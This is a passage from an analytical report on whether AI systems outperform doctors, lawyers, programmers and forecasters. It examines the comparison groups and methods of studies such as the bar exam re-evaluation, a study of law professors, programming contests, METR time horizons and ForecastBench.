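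The same calculation shows how much a crowd might change the MAI-DxO result. About 14 of the generalists attempted each case. If each had an independent 20% chance of being right and no two made the same mistake, the most common answer would be right 81% of the time, about level with MAI-DxO. The real figure would be much lower, because generalists tend to suspect the same common diseases and there were probably cases that none of them could solve. Still, the group could score far better than the 20% that individuals scored, and testers can calculate the group's score from answers they already have.

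In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models of the time on 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project. Combined answers from several models beat 85% of the individual physicians on average. But groups that included both physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only one kind. When the models were wrong, a physician often had the right answer, because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes.

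As models improve, physicians could contribute less, because there would be fewer AI errors for them to correct. A group of physicians and AI models can still benefit from a less accurate member if that member's vote counts for less and their mistakes differ enough from those of the others.

### The dispute over AI-only care

In the August 2026 *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that AI alone is likely to be better at medicine's cognitive tasks than doctors with or without AI, and that doctors may soon make an AI's decisions worse. They forecast more cautiously that such AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

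The essay reviews articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024, so it covers newer evidence than the meta-analysis of 83 studies, though it is an opinion piece. Its comparator is the licensed physician, and it argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. "Licensed physicians" includes everyone from new family doctors to leading specialists. The *Science* study and the MAI-DxO study support the claim about diagnosis for internists and generalists, but a claim about specialists would need different evidence.

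The more controversial argument compares AI alone with doctors who use AI. Emanuel and his co-authors state that when AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats humans working with AI. The trials of GPT-4 support this only partly. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using it on the diagnostic cases, but only one point higher on the management cases. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many fields, but mostly in single sessions without feedback.

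The pooled diagnoses are a stronger counterexample. The combined models were better than most physicians, yet adding physicians improved them. The results may differ because of how the diagnoses were combined. In the GPT-4 trials, a doctor could consult the AI and had the final say, so one person could overrule a correct answer. In the mixed groups, physicians gave their diagnoses independently and a formula combined them. The evidence that doctors worsen an AI's answers therefore counts against giving one doctor the final say, and a hospital could keep doctors involved without doing that.

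TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* summarises several objections from John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive. He objected that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some don't support the essay's thesis. These objections fairly describe much of the evidence. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports on two more AI systems that matched or beat physicians, again on simulated patients. The 76 Boston cases were real and the scoring was blinded, but nurses and doctors had gathered and written down all the information, so a score for "AI alone" on such records depends on their work.

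Whyte also cites research from February 2026 in which most patients couldn't communicate well enough with language models to benefit from the models' expertise. This finding concerns how well a patient performs with an AI. It is a serious problem for the claim that AI can replace doctors now, because an AI without a doctor has to rely on the patient for information. It doesn't show that a doctor with AI outperforms an AI that interviews patients well. Emanuel answers that his prediction is about the next four years, not present systems.

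The forecast's comparator can also change over time. The essay predicts that the gap will widen partly because doctors who rely on AI will lose skills. If that happens, an AI could overtake doctors in 2030 without being as good as the doctors of 2026. Anyone testing the forecast should record how well today's doctors perform without AI. The AGI survey similarly fixed its comparator at 2025.

Some of the disagreement is about what doctors' work includes. Whyte told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, and the AMA's framework for the use of AI gives doctors lasting responsibility for human connection and clinical judgement. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on AI the essay criticises, accepts much more of the case for AI. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he expects AI eventually to make sense of messy real cases, but he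 thinks the essay neglects what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and treatment, and how much patients will continue to value it. Diagnostic scores cannot settle that disagreement, whichever doctors the AI outperforms.

Both sides have interests at stake. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports the criticism that two of the essay's authors stand to profit from the future the essay promotes. Khosla invests in technology companies, and his son Neal, a co-author, runs a company that treats patients with AI. The AMA represents the doctors whom such companies might replace.

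Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly while receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. The study would not depend on notes written by clinicians, and it would test the AI on people who may not describe their symptoms clearly. To test the essay's claim about supervision, the researchers would also need a group of doctors who use MAI-DxO.

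## Does AI outperform lawyers?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the United States. It reported a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) first accepted that score and recalculated its percentile against different groups of people.

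| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking seems to come from a chart of February bar exam results in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. In the Illinois data, the median was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 scored 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July median. Even the July pool includes repeat takers, who make up about 23% of it nationally.

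The examiners don't publish percentiles for first-timers, so Martínez estimated them. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, took the mean from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On these assumptions, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Of the 69% who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats (62 − 31) / 69 = 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which its own conversion table assigns to a score of 300.)

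GPT-4 did better on the bar exam than the median first-time test taker but slightly worse than the median person who passed. On the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions, it beat only 15% of those who passed. The essay score is less certain because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays compared them with sample good answers and didn't report using a formal scoring guide.

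GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depended on its instructions. With minimal instructions, it scored at the 48th percentile of those who passed. When Martínez added worked examples, it rose to the 82nd.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the bar exam reject Martínez's conclusion. But his choice of comparison group is reasonable if the claim is about lawyers. He argues in NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* for comparing GPT-4 with first-time test takers, or with those who passed if the percentile is supposed to reflect an actual lawyer. Even those who passed had just spent months studying for the exam. Lawyers with 20 years of experience would probably score lower without preparation, though they are better lawyers. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points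 out that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so none of these percentiles describes current AI. More recent studies use tasks closer to what legal professionals do.

### Sixteen professors with three minutes per answer

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered about ten questions written by others. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the professors' shared textbook. The professors then saw pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them, and from each pair chose the one they would rather give a student.

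The AI answers won 75% of the comparisons with professors' answers. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports this figure alongside "nearly 3,000" comparisons, but some of the 2,918 comparisons were between the two AI systems, and none were between two professors.

The professors' win rates against the AI systems ranged from 3% to 51%, so the best professor was about level with the AI. When Salinas and colleagues ranked the professors and AI systems together, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. The best professor's result may be partly luck, since it is the highest of 16 and rests on about ten answers.

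The ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and makes the odds of winning depend on the difference in strength. This means that odds multiply, so the results against the AI can be used to estimate how professors would do against each other:

odds(A beats C) = odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C)

The best professor's odds against the AI were 51.15 to 48.85, or 1.05. The AI's odds against professors in general were 75.33 to 24.67, or 3.05. Multiplying these gives odds of 3.2, which suggests that the best professor would beat a typical colleague about 76% of the time, roughly as often as the AI did. The claim that AI outperforms law professors is therefore true in the same sense as the claim that this professor does. The estimate is rough because it treats the two AI systems as one competitor and the professors as another.

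The professors had about three minutes to write each answer, and the researchers asked them not to do research or think for long. For the sample answers they had written earlier, the instructions suggested imagining a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to attend. The professors reported that 14 of their 153 answers had required research or were on topics they didn't teach, and excluding these answers barely changed the results.

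In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says that the AI's answers were often more complete and covered exceptions that the professors left out. We would expect this if the professors were short of time. The researchers told the AI systems to match the typical length of a professor's answer, and differences in length and style explained only part of the AI's advantage. But a professor with half an hour and a library might have included the same exceptions. Three minutes is a fair limit for a claim about answering students after class, but not for one about who knows more contract law.

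### How the study counted harmful answers

The professors could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. For each answer, Salinas and colleagues calculated the share of judges who flagged it at least once, then averaged these shares, which gave 3.5% for the AI's answers and 12.1% for the professors' answers. These rates don't measure how many answers contained a legal error. A rate of 12% could mean that every judge flagged the same 12% of answers, or that about one judge in eight flagged each answer.

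Individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%. At least one professor therefore had a lower rate than either AI system, and comparing the systems with the best professor instead of the average would reverse the result.

Judges of legal writing often disagree. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. All 16 Stanford judges preferred the AI's answers on average, so the overall result doesn't depend on a few judges. They also agreed with each other more often than that preference alone would explain, which suggests that they had some standards in common.

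The comparison with newer models is less secure because it relies on an AI judge. After professors judged the original answers in August 2025, Salinas and colleagues used another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge answers from systems such as Claude Opus 4.7. It ranked every system above the average professor. On the original answers, Maverick had agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did, which is good evidence that it can judge the original systems. But nobody checked its verdicts on the newer systems against the professors' opinions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a different AI judge gave AI-written answers on a Polish legal exam much higher marks than the official examiners did. Maverick's ranking may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than the professors' own choices.

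It is also unclear how far the results apply outside contract law. Nyarko expects them to apply to many subjects, but mentions an earlier study by a Stanford colleague in which AI did less well on intellectual property. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and they came disproportionately from the most prestigious law schools.

### Practising lawyers without AI

The testing company Vals AI has compared legal AI products with practising lawyers. Its first comparison, the *Vals Legal AI Report*, appeared in February 2025 and covered four products and seven tasks. According to an article on Issuu, the lawyers came from a few large firms. LexBlog reports that they beat every AI product on two tasks and tied with the best one on a third. At least one product beat them on each of the other four tasks.

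This tally compares the best of several products on each task with a single lawyer baseline. That is reasonable for a firm that can buy a different product for each task, but it makes AI look better than a comparison with one product would. The companies also chose which tasks to enter.

Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers' two wins were in editing contracts and in research using EDGAR, the database of American companies' financial filings. Only one product attempted the EDGAR task. It scored 55.2%, against 70.1% for the lawyers, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*.

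In October 2025, Vals AI published a separate study of legal research. Four AI products and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about American law, according to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*. Three of the products were designed for legal work and the fourth was ChatGPT. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products scored within four points of each other. Alexi, one of the legal products, was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers, according to its maker's press release on Business Wire.

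The February and October research tasks were different, so AI's change from losing to winning doesn't show how much it improved. EDGAR research takes several steps, and the results of one search determine the next. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* notes that most of the October questions seem to have had direct answers, and that the lawyers generally needed less than an hour for each. The AI products had trouble with questions covering several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

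According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), the company described the October comparator as "the average lawyer, unaided by generative AI". An American law firm supplied the lawyers, who researched by traditional methods. At least one major AI vendor took part but didn't let its results be published, so the published products may be better than average. This probably doesn't explain the AI's lead, because ChatGPT scored about as well as those products.

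An average lawyer without AI is a good comparator for a firm whose lawyers still work without AI. But many lawyers now have access to the same products, and the study doesn't show how accurate they would be with them. It also wasn't designed to find the best legal researcher. If lawyers differ even half as much as the Stanford professors did, some may well be more accurate than Alexi.

### Experts, a model and a crowd predict the Supreme Court

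The best evidence comparing AI with pooled legal judgement is older and comes from predictions of US Supreme Court rulings. The predictions can be checked against the Court's decisions, so no one has to judge their quality.

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared how well a simple statistical model and 83 legal experts, mostly law professors, predicted Supreme Court decisions in 68 cases from the term that began in October 2002. The model used only six facts about each case, such as its subject and which lower court had decided it. The experts predicted cases in their own fields and could consult whatever they liked. The model got 75% of the outcomes right, and the experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time.

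The experts were slightly better than the model at predicting each justice's vote (67.9% correct versus 66.7%). A forecaster can get more votes right and still miss more outcomes, because one vote decides a close case. The Court overturns roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting a reversal would probably have beaten the typical expert's 59% accuracy on case outcomes.

Pooling a few experts' answers would have helped only a little. If each expert is right 59% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 63% of the time. Matching the model's 75% would take about 13 such experts, and more if they shared some of their mistakes, as colleagues in the same field probably would.

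A much larger crowd has done better. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, analysed over 600,000 predictions by more than 7,000 participants in an online tournament. They tried more than 275,000 ways of choosing and weighting the participants, such as giving more weight to those with good records. The crowd reached an accuracy of 80.8%.

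That is almost six points above the 2002 model, but the two predicted different cases. Members of the crowd could also revise their predictions after hearing the lawyers argue before the Court, while the 2002 experts had to commit to theirs earlier. The researchers simulated each crowd using only information available before the decision, but they tested so many crowds that the top result probably owes something to luck. The experiments still give a clear reason not to assume that an AI that outperforms individual legal experts also outperforms their combined knowledge.

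### Drafting, negotiation and liability

Students' questions, research questions and Supreme Court cases all come with the relevant facts written down. A client who wants to leave a lease may not mention an email that changed its terms, and a good lawyer knows to ask. None of these comparisons measured how well an AI would ask a client for missing facts.

It may take a specialist to see what is wrong with a long document. Nyarko had a Claude Opus model draft a company charter from a summary of an investment deal. The charter looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contract law, but a colleague who specialises in venture financing called it "total trash". After about a week of work on the instructions, and with standard industry templates to follow, the AI produced documents that several specialists considered very good. Nyarko describes this as anecdotal, but it suggests a risk in blind grading,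 since a panel of contract law professors might have given the first charter high marks.

Negotiation is harder to score because the result depends on the other side. Nyarko's lab has built a simulator in which students can practise negotiating mergers with an AI, but the simulator doesn't compare the AI with a human negotiator. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of a good contract. Many disputes settle before a court interprets the disputed clause, so researchers rarely learn which concessions were expensive.

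A client may also prefer a less accurate lawyer because the lawyer is liable for mistakes. Suppose that the error rates from the October research test applied to paid advice, with the AI wrong 20% of the time and the lawyer 29%, and that every mistake costs the client the same amount. If the client can recover a share *r* of the losses from the lawyer's mistakes but nothing from the AI's, the expected losses are equal when:

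0.29 × (1 − r) = 0.20, so r = 31%

Ignoring fees, the lawyer is the better choice if the client can recover more than 31% of the losses. The client may recover less than that, because clients usually have to prove negligence, and a reasonable mistake on a hard question may not qualify. A lawyer who checks the AI's answer and takes responsibility for it could offer the client greater accuracy and the option of suing if the answer is wrong.

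## Does AI outperform programmers?

Testers can check whether a program works by running it and looking at its output, so they don't need a panel of experts to judge it. Programming contests score people this way and attract many contestants. A single contest can therefore show how an AI compares with the average contestant, the best one and all of them combined.

### Programming contests

At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the company says the system had the same problem sheet and time limit as the students (The Decoder, 2025). According to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest one on its ninth submission.

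No human team solved that last problem, so all 139 teams combined also solved only 11. OpenAI's system therefore beat both the best team and all the teams combined. In the FrontierMath competition, the AI beat the average team but not the best team or the teams combined.

An AI can rank below the best human team overall and still solve a problem that no human team solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have put it in second place. *Gemini AI solves coding problem that stumped 139 human teams* reports that one of the ten was a problem no team solved.

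The students and the AI systems worked under the same five-hour limit but with different resources. The students had a ten-minute head start on Gemini, but they couldn't copy their best member. OpenAI had both GPT-5 and an experimental model generating solutions. The result shows that OpenAI's system could beat the best team within five hours, but not what resources it needed to do so.

The human competition is stronger at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which bring some of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan. In the heuristic division, competitors look for the best approximate solution to an open-ended problem. In the algorithm division, they write programs that compute exact answers efficiently. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly won the 2025 heuristic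 final. OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours and finished second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

In 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder programming contest. In the heuristic division, the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people, but Psyho guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm division, the AI solved all five problems in seven hours, while the 12 finalists solved three between them. The AI scored 8,300 points and the runner-up 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). The AI would probably have won a shorter contest too, since after two hours it had solved all but the two hardest problems and no human had solved more than one.

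Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had no internet access and used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computing power during the contest. It is unclear how much it used.

Another system outscored every contestant at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a specialised version of a Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best student scored 498.27.

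| Contest | Human field | Time limit | Best human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025 | 139 university teams | 5 hours | 11 of 12 problems | OpenAI 12, Gemini 10 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | 12 finalists | 10 hours | First place | OpenAI second |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 12 finalists | 7 hours | 4,300 points | OpenAI 8,300 |
| IOI 2026 | Secondary-school students | Same for both sides | 498.27 of 600 | Nemotron 535.4 |

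Ginsburg's tests on the 2025 IOI problems show how much a system can gain from extra computation. A smaller Nemotron model scored 291 points after training, well below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. It scored 468 when it could repeatedly generate, evaluate and refine its solutions.

An AI's overall rating is a better guide to its skill than its best result, because luck can inflate a single result, as it can for a top-scoring human. An AI with a 10% chance of winning any one contest has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat all 804 human entrants in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, reports that it spent about $1,300, mostly on access to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But the Russian outlet CNews, in *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов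 на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), adds that the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and that its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active users.

OpenAI's AtCoder victories are less likely to be luck, because it won both divisions by wide margins. They are also the strongest evidence here about the best individual programmers, since the IOI and the ICPC admit only students. But they only show skill at solving short, precisely specified problems that don't depend on anyone else's code.

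### Median and top teams on biomedical data

DREAM Challenges are open competitions in which teams build prediction models from biomedical data, and the organisers score the predictions on data the teams haven't seen. Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues compared AI-written programs with the median and the top team from three past challenges in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (*Cell Reports Medicine*, 2026). They asked eight language models to write two programs for each of four tasks, one in each of two programming languages. Only four models produced a program that completed any task.

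The table shows the best AI-written program for each task. Errors are root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The AUC is the ranking measure from the CAMELYON16 contest, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Measure | Best AI-written program | Median team | Top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy from a blood sample | Error in weeks (lower is better) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
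| Age of a placenta from chemical marks on its DNA | Error in weeks (lower is better) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth from vaginal bacteria | AUC | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth from vaginal bacteria | AUC | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

An AI-written program beat the top team on placental age (*p* = 0.02). On the other three tasks, the best AI-written program did about as well as the median team and worse than the top team, though the gap with the top team on preterm birth could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The median team did little better than guessing on the two preterm tasks, so matching it there shows little skill. The top team's predictions of early preterm birth were much better.

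The AI column also shows the score of the best of several programs, which Sarwal and colleagues identified by their scores on the test data. That is fair when comparing AI with the top team, because the organisers identified that team in the same way. But a researcher who asks one model for one program can't expect to get the score in the table.

In other respects, the conditions favoured the human teams. They had three months, while the successful models wrote their code within two minutes. On three of the tasks, teams could typically submit three to five attempts and see the accuracy of each on the test data, but the models got one attempt. The teams also had more data for the preterm tasks.

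On the placental age task, neither side got feedback from the test data. The top team used a complicated multi-stage method and extra clinical information, but still lost to a simpler standard method chosen by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The top teams might also have done worse on the other tasks without feedback, but one task is too little evidence to tell. The successful models are all old now, so the results are a poor guide to how a current AI would rank.

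### When people overtake the AI

Whether AI outperforms programmers can depend on how much time both are given. The most direct evidence comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks published in 2024 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high.

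The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. The human result was the best of four eight-hour attempts, rather than the work of one person over 32 hours, so part of the humans' improvement came from selection. Picking the best attempt is reasonable for a task such as making a program faster, because anyone can time the four versions and keep the fastest.

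RE-Bench tested AI from 2024, so its crossover point is out of date. Anthropic's 2026 figures are more recent but cover only one task, speeding up code that trains a language model. Anthropic reports that a skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast, and that its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic measured the model's speedup itself.

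Mythos Preview's 52x speedup is far more than a skilled person achieves in a working day, but that doesn't make it 13 times as good as a person who reaches 4x. The comparison depends on how quickly people would run out of improvements. Suppose a programmer needs six hours to reach 4x, which means doubling the code's speed twice. Reaching 52x takes about 5.7 doublings. If every doubling takes three hours, the programmer reaches 52x in about 17 hours. If the first takes two hours and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, it takes about 102 hours. If the programmer never finds the necessary ideas, it never happens. The four-to-eight-hour figure fits all three cases, so it doesn't show how a top specialist would do in a month.

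### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, uses people to establish how long tasks are, not to set a score for the AI to beat. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

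A simple curve of this kind makes the odds of success equal to the horizon *H* divided by the task's length *t*:

chance of success = H / (H + t)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. These percentages assume a particular steepness for the curve of success rate against task length. METR fits the steepness to each agent's results, so the real percentages differ.

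A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent beats an expert. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and a company that gave one to a suitable engineer would hope for a higher success rate. The agent may still be the better choice if it costs much less and the company can easily tell when it has failed. The horizon also isn't the time the agent spends working, since the agent may finish a 12-hour task in one hour.

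The human times depend on who supplied them. In METR's original study, published in 2025, these people were mostly professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, but they were new to the code they were working on. METR also had contractors attempt tasks from its own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the projects' maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may therefore be able to do much less of a maintainer's work than one would expect from that figure.

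Excluding failed attempts, by contrast, makes the measured times too short. The original study calculated a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only. Suppose that five engineers would need 4, 6, 9, 16 and 30 hours for a task, but anyone who hasn't finished after eight hours gives up. The two who finish have a geometric mean of √(4 × 6) = 4.9 hours, although the median engineer needs nine. The task then looks easier than it is, and an agent that completes it gets too little credit.

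For the longest tasks, the human times are often estimates. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only 5 of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the exact number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the best models can do nearly all of its tasks. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

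METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the results. Models were still improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those requiring judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

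The first of these results compares the models with a standard that METR's staff set, so it doesn't show how many human-designed evaluations the staff would have found useful. But it suggests that AI's success on coding tasks with automatic checks may not extend to deciding what is worth building.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. Its main evidence is data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This evidence is useful because the tasks came from actual work. However, employees choose what to give the AI, and if they respond to a better model by giving it vaguer and harder tasks, its success rate may hardly change.

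### Developers working on their own code

Maintainers know why their code is written as it is and which changes would cause trouble later, so they are harder to outperform than the newcomers who supplied METR's task times. METR's first trial with maintainers ran from February to June 2025. As Willison describes, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

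This trial shows that AI tools that did well on other coding tests could make experts slower on familiar code. It had no arm in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether AI outperforms a maintainer.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

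Some developers refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose this developer has three such tasks and seven others that take two hours either way. All ten take 74 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 73%. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial will find no saving.

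METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up by more than the trial measured, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

The average could also hide large differences between developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The estimate for the developer who seemed to benefit most was 25%, but some of that may be luck, since it is the highest of 57 estimates. The reanalysis also lacks data on tasks that developers never submitted.

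METR's newest trial uses developers with an older AI, rather than developers without AI, as the comparison group. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

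Giving everyone an AI and the same task avoids the refusals and withheld tasks that spoiled the second trial. But the 1.8x measures the advantage of one model over another when people use them, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown from 2025, which was measured against work done without AI. It also counts only the hours people spent actively working and leaves out the cost of running the models. Because the participants worked on a script that METR chose, the pilot doesn't show how much Fable 5 would help maintainers with code they have known for years.

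## Does AI outperform the best forecasters?

Testers can compare AI with amateur forecasters, professionals, teams or gamblers. In 2026, whether AI outperformed humans depended on which of these groups it was compared with.

| Human comparator | Test | Result for the best AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of the general public | ForecastBench, October 2025 | Ahead |
| Individual entrants in an open contest | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | First, second and fifth place |
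| Median forecast of superforecasters | ForecastBench, July 2026 | Too close to call |
| Team of ten professionals | FutureEval, summer 2026 | Behind by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance |
| Market price | ForecastBench, August 2026 | None clearly ahead |

The rows run roughly from the lowest bar to the highest, though superforecasters have sometimes been more accurate than the market.

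Both medians in the table use the group's middle forecast on each question, so the "superforecaster median" reflects an aggregated crowd rather than a typical superforecaster, who would probably do worse. An AI that matches this median has therefore probably outperformed most individual superforecasters, though perhaps not the best ones.

### Superforecasters from 2024, AI from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions*, taken from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes market questions as the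 better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which suits language models.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, long before the newest AI systems existed. The two sides therefore answered different questions, and a raw comparison would favour whichever side had easier ones. ForecastBench corrects for this with a difficulty adjustment. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

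adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − market price's squared error

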